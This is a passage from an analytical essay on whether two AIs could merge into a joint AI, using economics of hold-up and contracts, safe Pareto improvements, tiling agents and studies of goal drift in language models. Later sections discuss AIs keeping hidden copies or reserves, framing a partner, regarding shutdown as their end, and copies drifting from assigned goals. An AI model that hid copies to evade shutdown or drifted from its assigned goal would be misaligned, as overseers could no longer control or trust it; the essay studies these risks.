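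In the original scheme, each party sends a representative to play for it, and the parties agree to give their representatives goals that differ from their own. If a fight over these substitute goals goes badly, the parties suffer less than they would if the representatives had fought over the real ones. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that each party must be sure the other's representative really has the substitute goal, which takes a great deal of insight into how that representative makes decisions. Readable AIs might provide this insight, but people generally can't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for promises that an observer can check afterwards from what the players did.

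*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the token game as its main device. The players agree beforehand what they will really do for each combination of moves, then write their moves on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. The paper applies this to a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would never concede by default, because swerving is always better for it. But 8 is the largest total available, and the players can share it if player 1 promises to pay player 2 afterwards.

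| Moves on paper | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players really do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

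Every payoff in the token game is half the Chicken payoff plus 2.5. This halves every difference between payoffs, so the choice between daring and swerving is the same as in Chicken. If the players would have crashed in Chicken, they will both write "dare" here and lose 2 instead of 9. The token game keeps some risk of a crash because without one, each player would have more reason to dare. Neither player has to reveal or agree on what would have happened in Chicken.

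The guarantee assumes that nobody plays a move that is always worse than another, and that players treat two games with the same structure the same way. Both assumptions are mild, and they seem more likely to hold for AIs that maximise an explicit utility function than for people, who might find a loss of 2 much less frightening than a loss of 9.

A more serious limit is that many games leave no room for a safe improvement of this kind. Without the option to concede, the two drivers can get at most 6 in total, which they already get when only one of them swerves. The token game can't make both drivers better off than they are with 5 and 1, or with 1 and 5, so it has to leave player 1's payoffs of 5 and 1 as they are. A rule that multiplies payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant can leave two different numbers unchanged only if it changes nothing, so a crash still means a loss of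 9.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper offers a way around this, in which the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the token game ends. With outside money available, safe improvements exist in essentially every game except those where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In tests on randomly generated games, the paper's extensions made safe improvements more common and larger than earlier methods had, and payments between players helped most. But if AIs kept merging until only two were left, as Dai imagined, those two might find no outsider rich enough to buy the contract.

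DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their default strategies. If the result would be wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they stick to their defaults. The two assistants could use this method to agree to meet in slot 3 whenever their choices clash, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

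DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if a program's owner holds certain beliefs, adding renegotiation to the program never worsens the result the owner expects. Mainly, the owner must be certain that other programs won't punish the program for being willing to renegotiate. This means that any program that doesn't renegotiate with it must treat it exactly as it would have treated the default strategy alone. They think punishment would be implausible, since merely adding this willingness does the other programs no harm.

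That seems right if the defaults stay the same, but the players choose the defaults too. If a clash ends in slot 3, an assistant gets 1 for its principal whether it insists on the favourite slot or gives way. Since insisting loses nothing, both may insist every time and always end up in slot 3, even though slots 1 and 2 each produce twice as much in total. A token game guards against this by keeping the stakes in proportion, which is also why it can't always make a clash less harmful.

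The players also have to agree on which improvement to make, and each will prefer a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer noticed this problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each player does at least as well by naming a set generous enough to guarantee both players at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1.

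They also show that players can fail to improve on the guaranteed minimum, and in some disputes that minimum is very low. When two AIs have 100 units to divide, giving all 100 to one AI is efficient, so each AI's guaranteed minimum is 0. These programs could prevent a war that would be worse than surrender, but the AIs would still have to bargain over all 100 units.

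## Whether merging removes hold-up

AIs could face hold-up just as the supplier that built a plant next to its only customer did. Suppose AI A can spend 60 on an asset that is worth 100 if A works with AI B, but only 10 anywhere else. The investment would make the pair 40 better off. They can't fix a price in advance, and they split evenly whatever they gain by dealing with each other. Once A has spent the 60, it could still sell the asset elsewhere for 10, so dealing with B gains the pair 90. A gets 10 + 45 = 55, and B gets 45. A foresees that it would lose 5, so it doesn't invest, and the gain of 40 is lost.

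B also loses from this, and could sincerely promise A 75 beforehand. But once the asset exists, A can't recover the 60 whatever happens, so B has an incentive to renegotiate. A little protection would be enough for A to invest. If the asset were worth more than 20 elsewhere, A's share would exceed 60.

### Merging to avoid hold-up

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) argues that companies often merge to avoid hold-up. In its example, a newspaper publisher hires a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can find excuses to push the price down to almost $3,500. The press owner can also threaten to stop printing, since a newspaper that misses a day loses a lot of money. If the publisher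 owns the press, neither problem arises. The paper notes that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, which can wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally don't.

Their best-known case is General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. This protected Fisher's investment in specialised machines but left General Motors dependent on Fisher. Demand for closed cars then grew quickly. General Motors came to think the price too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. In 1926 General Motors bought the rest of Fisher. The account relies partly on testimony that Alfred Sloan, who had run General Motors, gave more than 25 years later. The government was then trying to prove that General Motors had bought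 Fisher for a different reason, so Sloan's explanation suited General Motors.

*Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) describes the 1978 work as an extension of Coase's theory of the firm. The 1978 work explained one cost of using the market, but a merger could remove that cost only for things a company can own. Klein and colleagues give the example of a farmer with $400,000 worth of ripe peaches. Picking them should cost $45,000, but if the pickers' union can keep other workers out, it can demand $390,000. The farmer can't solve this by buying the workers, because slavery is illegal.

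### What a change of owner leaves in place

Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that this difficulty affects mergers in general. They asked why opportunism should disappear when the owner of one company becomes an "equally self-interested employee" of the other. On their account, owning an asset means having the right to decide everything about it that the contract leaves open. If a contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. When one party buys that right, the other loses it and has less reason to invest.

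Suppose A and B are companies run by their owners, and the 60 is mostly the effort of A's owner, which no court can measure. B's owner can also put 20 of effort into improving B's business. The improvement stays with the business and is worth 30 if the two people work together and 20 if they part. If A buys B, A's owner could get 80 from the first asset without any help from B's former owner.

| | What A's owner gets for spending 60 | What B's owner gets for spending 20 | Total net gain |
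|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 55, so doesn't invest | 25, so invests | 10 |
| A buys B | 90, so invests | 5, so doesn't invest | 40 |
| B buys A | 45, so doesn't invest | 25, so invests | 10 |
| One decision-maker with one goal | Invests | Invests | 50 |

A should buy B, but the purchase moves the hold-up problem to B's former owner, who now withholds effort because A would own any improvement. Grossman and Hart conclude that the best owner is usually the party whose investment matters most, and that two companies should stay separate if both investments matter.

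They found some support for this in American insurance. Agents who own their client list can take those clients to another insurer. Such agents brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, where renewals depend heavily on the agent's service, but only about 12% for life insurance, where customers seldom switch. Other differences between the two businesses could also explain the gap.

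A joint AI would be in the last row of the table. It would compare 60 with 100 and 20 with 30, and make both investments. Nobody would have to divide the proceeds afterwards. Grossman and Hart allow for something similar when they say that a manager who can run both companies equally well should control both. They also point out that a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may get no better service, since the lawyer still decides how hard to work. Merging two AIs would avoid this problem because the joint AI would replace both of them, leaving no former owner to withhold effort.

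This assumes that the returns can serve either party's goal. If the 60 would otherwise have served A's goal and the 100 could serve only B's, a joint AI with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would value the 60 at 42 and the 100 at 30, and would leave the asset alone. That wouldn't be hold-up, because it would follow from the terms both parties had accepted.

### Spending before the weights are fixed

A joint AI can't make investments before it exists. If A buys the asset while the parties are still bargaining over weights, A's fallback includes the 10 that the asset would fetch elsewhere, not the 60 that A paid. Under an even split, A again ends up with the equivalent of 55, which is less than it paid, so it does better to wait and let the joint AI invest. Waiting may do little harm, but if a year of negotiation would reduce the asset's value from 100 to 85, the two parties together lose 15 by waiting.

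Some investments must be made before the merger because the merger depends on them. A might have to redesign itself so that B can identify its goals and check how the joint AI will use them. Suppose the redesign uses computing worth 60, adds 100 to the value of a merger with B, and would be worth 10 with any other partner. As in the first example, which has the same numbers, A will refuse to make the investment. A could keep a copy of its old self and switch back, but it couldn't recover the computing it had used.

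A could instead choose a design that suits many partners. Klein and colleagues expect companies to make less specialised investments to avoid being locked in, and AIs would have the same incentive. If a standard design also cost 60 but was worth 90 with B and 40 elsewhere, A would get 40 + 25 = 65 and would go ahead. The pair would gain 30 instead of the 40 possible with the specialised design. This remedy needs other possible partners, so it would no longer work if AIs kept merging until only two were left.

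B could also pay half the cost in advance. If A then did the work, A would finish 25 ahead and B 15 ahead. But A might take the 30 and do nothing, so now B risks a loss.

### Showing one's code

Disclosing code is also an investment of this kind, and no backup can undo it. The two AIs in the earlier example could each get 20 alone or 50 by merging. Suppose A's code contains a method that would let B earn another 20 by itself. Once B has read the code, B's fallback is 40, and an even split of the gains from merging gives A 40 and B 60. A has lost 10 by disclosing its code, and it can't threaten to take the method back. If B's code contains a method equally useful to A, the two losses cancel out. Otherwise, A has a reason to delay the inspection that the merger requires.

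Disclosure can also discourage investments that have nothing to do with the code. *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) studies a buyer who invests in secret and then faces a seller with all the bargaining power. If investment costs are strictly convex (roughly, they rise at an increasing rate), the buyer makes a net gain, and total welfare is higher than if the seller could see the product's value to the buyer.

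A simpler case shows why secrecy can help. Suppose a buyer can spend 15 to make a product worth either 100 or 60 to itself, with equal probability, and the product costs the seller nothing to supply. A seller who can see the value charges the full value, so the buyer can't recover the 15 and doesn't invest. A seller who can't see the value charges 60, because the buyer will always accept that price, while charging 100 would bring in only 50 on average. The buyer then gains 20 on average, which is more than the 15 it spends, so it invests.

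Open code could therefore make possible some deals that secrecy would have prevented, but it could also discourage the investments that make deals valuable. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose would help with both problems, though A would still have to make sure that B's commitments covered whatever B might learn.

### Who transfers first

The handover is the last chance for hold-up. By then, the parties have agreed on the weights and inspected the joint AI, but one of them may have to give up its resources before the other does. Companies don't have this problem in the same form, because under Delaware law everything the merging companies own passes to the survivor when the merger takes effect.

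Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain that an exchange can end unfairly if it stops after one party has delivered but before the other has. In their example, two strangers want to reveal their identities at the same moment, so a third party they both trust has to collect both identity cards and then pass them on.

The joint AI could act as this third party, since both AIs have checked its code. But if it maximizes a simple weighted sum of their goals, it would do very little to protect whichever AI transfers its resources first. Suppose A transfers its resources, and B then refuses to transfer its own unless the joint AI devotes 90 of the final 100 to B's goal. With equal weights, the joint AI values a unit for either goal equally. The two parties get a total of 40 without B's resources and 100 with them, so the joint AI accepts. A gets 10, although it could have had 20 by staying out.

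In 2009 a commenter raised this problem of who transfers first with Dai, comparing it to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three. Dai proposed a fallback clause. If only one party transfers its resources, the joint AI acts exactly as that party would have. It pursues the combined goal only when it has received both parties' resources.

| | B transfers | B holds back |
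|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |
| **A holds back** | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

With the clause, neither party loses by going first, and each gains 30 by transferring if the other does. B's demand for 90 also fails, because A would have refused it.

This solution makes the joint AI more complicated. To act exactly as A would, the joint AI needs A's whole way of making decisions, and B will insist on inspecting that too. B therefore learns how A would respond if B withheld resources. The joint AI must also be able to tell whether a party has transferred everything, which is difficult if that party has concealed resources.

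### If the party that held back grows stronger

The clause makes the joint AI behave as A would, but it can't restore the position A had before the transfer. Suppose A transfers at once and B finds reasons to delay. B builds more machines until it could get 40 alone instead of 20, then asks for new weights. The joint AI bargains, because A would. With fallbacks of 20 and 40, A again gets 40 and B gets 60, so B has gained 10 by waiting.

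B might have grown just as much if A had never transferred anything. If so, the clause has worked, because A is no worse off than if it had kept its resources. The joint AI can also go on building with A's resources, as A would have done. A is worse off only from changes that the transfer caused. For example, its machines may have stood idle during the move, or it may have stopped preparing for a conflict because it expected to merge. If these changes reduce A's fallback to 10, the same bargaining gives A 35 and B 65.

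The parties could prevent this by programming the joint AI to refuse any new terms, even ones A would accept. If B could get only 40 alone, it would then do better to transfer and take its 50. But if B had grown until it could get 55 alone, it would walk away, leaving A with 20 and the two with a total of 75 instead of 100.

A short deadline would help whether the joint AI bargains or refuses new terms. Suppose B's fallback grows by 1 each hour. If the joint AI bargains, an hour's delay gains B only half a unit. If it refuses, B needs 30 hours before staying out becomes as good as merging. The parties could also stop all new building, while observing each other, until both have transferred. Neither measure deals with a party that grew stronger before the handover began, and another LessWrong commenter warned that a weaker party may prolong the negotiations to gain strength.

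### Transferring in instalments

In 2009, a commenter suggested to Dai that the parties could instead transfer their resources gradually, each waiting for the other at every step. Another objected that if the parties can make each step completely safe, they can transfer everything at once, and if they can't, they still risk losing something.

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, show that a small risk can be acceptable. In their model, a seller makes an investment that benefits a buyer, and no court will make the buyer pay for it. If the seller had to invest everything at once, the buyer would then pay nothing, so the seller would never invest. But if the seller invests a little and waits for payment before continuing, the buyer has a reason to pay, because it would otherwise lose the rest of the investment.

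In the numerical example, the ideal investment is 1, which produces a net gain of 1. After each instalment, the relationship has a 10% chance of ending for outside reasons. The formula gives first instalments of about 0.20, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The first alone produces 70% of the ideal gain, and the first five together produce 91%. As the chance of the relationship ending approaches zero, the total gain approaches the ideal.

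The instalments have to shrink because the buyer compares what it would save by not paying with what it would lose if the investment stopped. As the buyer has less left to lose, each payment must be smaller. There also can't be a last instalment that everyone can foresee. The buyer wouldn't pay for it, so the seller wouldn't make it. The instalment before it would then become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out every instalment back to the first. Pitchford and Snyder avoid this by assuming that the seller can divide the investment as finely as it likes.

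Klein and colleagues noticed the same unravelling when companies rely on the promise of future business to keep each other honest. One remedy they give is a reputation that a company can sell, so that cheating loses it money even in its final deal. A merging AI plans to shut down and won't need its reputation afterwards. If B holds back, other AIs might refuse to merge with it later, but that threat disappears when only two AIs are left.

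If Pitchford and Snyder's reasoning carries over to mergers, two AIs could safely pool most of their computing power and raw materials in this way. A single large asset is harder to pool. Suppose B has only a power station left to transfer. Keeping it is worth 30 to B, and completing the merger would bring B only another 10, so B will keep it. The parties should therefore transfer large assets early, while each still has more to lose by stopping. If both have a large asset, one of them still has to transfer first, and that one needs Dai's clause.

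An AI may also have privileges and obligations that involve outsiders, as the commenter who objected to instalments mentioned. For example, A might have a contract for cheap chips that it can transfer to the joint AI only with the supplier's consent. If the contract is worth 25 to the merger and the AIs ask for consent only after transferring everything else, the supplier can demand nearly 25 to agree. The AIs would do better to get consent before either transfers anything, while they can still call off the merger.

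## Whether a party can defect after the merger

When the handover is complete, both AIs have shut down and the joint AI holds everything they owned, so neither of the original AIs is left to go back on the terms. By contrast, Schrempp could change the structure of DaimlerChrysler because he was still there after the merger.

This is probably the best argument for merging, but it works only if each party has really handed over everything and the joint AI keeps pursuing the goal the parties gave it.

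### Hidden copies and reserves

B can check every line of the joint AI's code and still not know whether A has kept something back, such as a secret data centre. A proof about the code covers only the joint AI. To rule out a secret data centre, A would have to prove that it has none anywhere else in the world.

Suppose A and B each owe 50 to the joint AI, which divides the total equally between their goals. If A hides 10, the joint AI receives 90 and gives each goal 45. A's goal also gets the hidden 10, for a total of 55. The parties have agreed that the joint AI will confiscate any hidden reserve it finds and give the cheater's goal only 40.

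| | A's goal gets | B's goal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both transfer everything | 50 | 50 |
| A hides 10, and the joint AI never finds it | 55 | 45 |
| A hides 10, and the joint AI finds it | 40 | 60 |
| Both hide 10, and the joint AI finds neither reserve | 50 | 50 |

If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding gives A's goal 55 − 15*p* on average, which is more than 50 whenever *p* is below one third. If both AIs hide for this reason, they get the same even split as if they had been honest, minus whatever the hidden 20 could have added if combined with the rest.

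A harsher penalty would deter a cheat who is less likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to cut the cheat's share below 30. But an honest AI could then lose 20 over a forgotten account, and B might try to frame A. Under Dai's fallback clause, B has inspected A's whole way of making decisions, so B may know enough to build a copy of A and leave it for the joint AI to find.

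The parties would also have to write the penalty into the joint AI's program. If the joint AI only added the two goals with equal weights, it might value 10 units spent on A's goal the same as 10 spent on B's, and so have no reason to look for A's reserve.

The passage of time helps the honest party because the joint AI can keep looking for A's reserve. A 5% chance of discovery each year adds up to 34% after eight years. The joint AI also has A's records, since Dai has the parties transfer all their information. A would have to delete every trace of the reserve from them without leaving a suspicious gap. But the reserve could grow before anyone finds it. A hidden copy of A would need little storage at first, and it would know how the joint AI works because A helped design the joint AI.

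Some AIs may be more willing to shut down than others. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight language models to give particular answers about what "I" refers to, and asked each whether it would approve its own shutdown if an identical system took over its work. The original models approved in 47% of answers, compared with 95% for models trained to identify with their goal and 11% for those trained to identify with the running process. These choices were hypothetical, and the replacement was identical to the model, whereas a joint AI would give A's goal half the weight. Still, a partner would want to know whether A regards shutting down as the end of A, because that would give A a motive to keep a copy even if it expected no material gain.

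A merged corporation has a milder version of this problem. An account that a manager failed to mention still passes to the surviving company, and a court can order its return. Nobody can secretly keep a copy of a factory. But people can leave with what they know, as when insurance agents take their clients to a rival.

### Trusting a successor

B could also lose its share even if nobody cheated, because the joint AI's goal could change. The joint AI will learn, rewrite its own code and build successors, so the code the parties checked may not run for long.

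Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied part of this problem in 2013. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes their "tiling agents" problem as one in which an agent wants to be sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals.

Suppose the joint AI acts only when it can prove that an action serves the agreed goal, and it plans to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's decisions in advance, so it has to prove that whenever the successor proves an action serves the goal, the action does serve it. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the joint AI has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about every statement can also prove false statements. A joint AI with a sound proof system therefore can't approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does.

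An AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms. But if every generation has to be weaker than the last, eventually one won't be able to prove enough to do anything useful.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses some ways around this. The successor could be limited to searching for proofs, with the original checking each one and acting on it. A self-modifying AI could be limited in which parts of its code it may rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this.

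For a joint AI, limits on rewriting seem the most practical of these. The parties could freeze the goal and the program that checks proofs, and let the joint AI improve everything else. But the neural network that identifies forests would have to keep learning, and if it gradually started counting timber plantations as forests, the joint AI would make different decisions even though its goal hadn't changed.

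*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the obstacle applies to agents that require proof, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility can act on probabilities. It adds that proofs about the real world rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. Dai's joint AI is supposed to maximise expected utility, so the objection applies to it, and it could accept a successor that would very probably keep the goal.

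Small risks add up over many generations, though. If each successor has a 99% chance of keeping the goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 generations is about 37%. If each has a 99.99% chance, it is about 99%. The joint AI would also have to estimate these chances for successors more intelligent than itself, which *Embedded Agency* treats as a harder version of the problem.

### Goal drift in language models

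No merged AI exists to observe, but researchers have measured how well language models keep a goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news reports containing arguments for the other goal, but no order to change.

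The researchers ran each test with 20 different random seeds. They scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much smaller a share of its budget a model invested according to its goal than it did in an undisturbed run. With a plain instruction, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

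The models did worse when they had to pursue another goal temporarily and then return to their main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still invested correctly after 64 steps, but it sometimes failed to sell stocks that no longer suited its goal. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that models drift partly because they imitate the behaviour already in their record.

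*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under the same kind of pressure, all except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where models sorted a hospital queue, most recovered well, so the effect depends on the task.

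Another of their tests is closer to a merger. A model spent 15 steps maximising profit, and the researchers then changed the goal in its original instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. A joint AI would start with the records of two AIs that had always pursued other goals. If it worked like these models, the information that Dai wants the parties to transfer could pull it away from the agreed goal.

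The joint AI might also drift towards one party's goal. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. Agents generally gave up rules that conflicted with values like security much more readily than rules that supported them, although Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Saebo and colleagues think the agents hold some values more strongly, probably because of their training. If the parties built the joint AI by adapting A's network, A's old goal might be the strongly held one. The joint AI would then serve B's goal less over time, and A could have predicted this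 when it offered its network.

An agent that learns from experience can change even when nobody is trying to change it. *SEABench* (2026) describes two ways this can happen: the agent may optimise too narrowly for success at its current task, or adapt too broadly to what users tell it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it built up a memory of strategies from past work. With the memory, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Such changes can be abrupt, because a single incident in the agent's experience can trigger them.

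The most recent evidence is more reassuring. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built video games from scratch, which took hours and around 1,000 calls to the model. A language model reviewed samples of each agent's work and judged that they still served the task in 100% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke rules about how to work, for example by starting to write code when told only to plan.

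These agents had little reason to change their goal, and they ran for only hours, while a joint AI would run for much longer. Drift is also hard to define. On the benchmark's large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in only 91.4% of the operations sampled from the last quarter of a run, but nearly all the departures served the goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no general criterion for goal drift. Two merging AIs would need one before they shut down, because afterwards neither could object if the joint AI's goal drifted as it learned.

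Drift may be rarer in a joint AI than in a merged corporation, though it would be much harder to reverse. The balance of DaimlerChrysler's board changed within about a year of the merger. But people outside a merged company can see such a change, sue over it or sell their shares, and DaimlerChrysler was eventually able to sell Chrysler.

### Copies with jobs of their own

Dai expected a merger to avoid agency costs, but a joint AI that managed forests and telescopes all over the world would be unlikely to run as a single process. *AGIs as collectives* points out that even if developers train only one highly capable AI, they will have strong reasons to make many copies of it to do more work.

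The usual reply is that the copies share one goal. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that a firm of such copies will look from the outside like a unified intelligence, and that each copy's knowledge will pass to the others intact. If that is right, the joint AI would have almost no trouble keeping its copies working together.

But identical copies can still have different goals if they have different jobs. Suppose the joint AI tells one copy to look after the forests and another to look after the telescopes. An action that adds 6 to the forests and takes 8 from the telescopes looks good to the first copy, but the joint AI would reject it because it weights the two equally. The two copies are then much like the heads of research who competed for a budget after their companies merged. The joint AI could tell each copy to pursue the whole goal instead, but then the forest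 copy would have to find out what the telescopes need before acting.

The reply also assumes that the goal doesn't refer to the copy pursuing it. "Keep the telescopes running" gives every copy the same goal, but "keep yourself running" gives each copy a different one. Before any extra training, fewer than 1% of the answers Hao and Ho collected described an identical system as "me". Copies like these could still cooperate perfectly on an impersonal goal, but if training had left them with any concern for themselves, it might not extend to the other copies.

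Copies also learn different things. If each has a one in a thousand chance of drifting in a given year, then in a joint AI with 10,000 copies, ten will drift every year on average. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how the damage could spread. An agent discovers that breaking a rule benefits it, others imitate it, and the violation becomes normal. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that damage could also spread when a capable copy takes over work from a cheaper, weaker one and continues its mistakes.

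The joint AI would therefore need to monitor its copies, and Jensen and Meckling counted monitoring as an agency cost. It could read a copy's complete records, test it on invented cases, or replace it with the version both parties had inspected. Replacement would erase whatever the copy had learned, so the joint AI would have to choose between losing useful experience and tolerating some drift. A company has a much harder time monitoring its managers and correcting drift, because it can't read their minds or return them to an earlier state.

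### Owners and governments

So far we have assumed that A owns what it transfers. In practice, a company would probably own A's computers, hold A's bank accounts in the company's name and keep backups of A. If the company restarted A from a backup after the merger, an AI outside the joint AI would again be pursuing A's goal, even though A had hidden nothing.

A government could do something similar by seizing A's machines. Suppose 40 of the 50 units A transferred are computers in that government's country, and it takes them and uses them for A's original goal. The joint AI has 60 units left. If it still splits its resources equally between the two goals, A's goal gets 40 + 30 = 70 and B's gets 30.

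The parties could foresee this and agree that the joint AI would make up the difference. It would then give 50 of its remaining 60 to B's goal and 10 to A's, so that each goal again received 50. But if the government had used the computers for its own purposes, A's goal would be left with only 10 because of something A never wanted and couldn't prevent. A might refuse to merge on those terms.

The mere possibility of a seizure also gives outsiders bargaining power. The owner of a data centre could threaten to switch it off unless the joint AI served the owner's interests, and the joint AI might have to give in. Dai argued that an AI under human control would have trouble merging with one that is not. The difficulty continues after the merger, because whoever controls the buildings and the power supply still controls them after A is shut down.

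Legal rights for AIs would help. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, because this would give them less reason to attack humanity. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) adds a right to earn wages instead of being forced to work. With such rights, A could own what it gave to the joint AI, and the joint AI could sue a former owner. But the joint AI would then depend on courts, which Dai had hoped to make unnecessary.

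Owners could also join the agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which will dominate. AI would help each country bind itself, and third parties would help enforce the deal. If both governments had accepted the joint AI's terms, they would have less reason to interfere with it, but a government that later regretted the deal would still have police and soldiers near the machines.

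A merged corporation has this problem too, because governments can nationalise it or break it up. But it owns its property in its own name, and the previous owners of its two halves have no right to take their assets back. A joint AI is in a weaker position as long as AIs can't own anything.

### When only two groups are left

For minds that can modify themselves but can't merge, Dai proposed adopting a common utility function instead, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change.

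In this arrangement, both parties continue to exist. Each still runs on its own machines and might have stored its old goal, so either could change back years later. The third party therefore has to keep watching after the two have modified themselves, to make sure neither reverses the change. The parties have to pay for this supervision for as long as the agreement lasts, which is the kind of permanent cost that Dai's merger was meant to avoid.

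The third party may also have its own interests. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, and C supervises while A and B adopt a common goal. C would then face a coalition twice as strong as it is, so it might refuse to help, demand a share of the gains, or falsely report a violation. If C supervises honestly, A and B become one group, and nobody is left to supervise an agreement between that group and C.

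The last two groups could try to build a supervisor together, using Dai's method of secure joint construction. Two groups that can build a supervisor they both trust could build a joint AI instead, but a supervisor could be much simpler. It might only have to compare the code on each group's machines with an agreed text and switch off any machine that didn't match. The groups could probably check such a program completely, even if a joint AI was too complicated for them to verify. The supervisor would still miss any machine it had no record of, and each group would have to give it the power to switch off everything the group owned.

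Without a supervisor, the two groups would have to rely on the threat of retaliation, as Fearon's two states do when they leave each other's spy satellites alone. That may be enough while the groups are about equally strong, but if one grew much faster than the other, the stronger group would have less and less reason to fear retaliation.

Merging corporations don't have this problem, because the courts that enforce their agreements don't compete with them. Those courts remain no matter how few companies are left in an industry.
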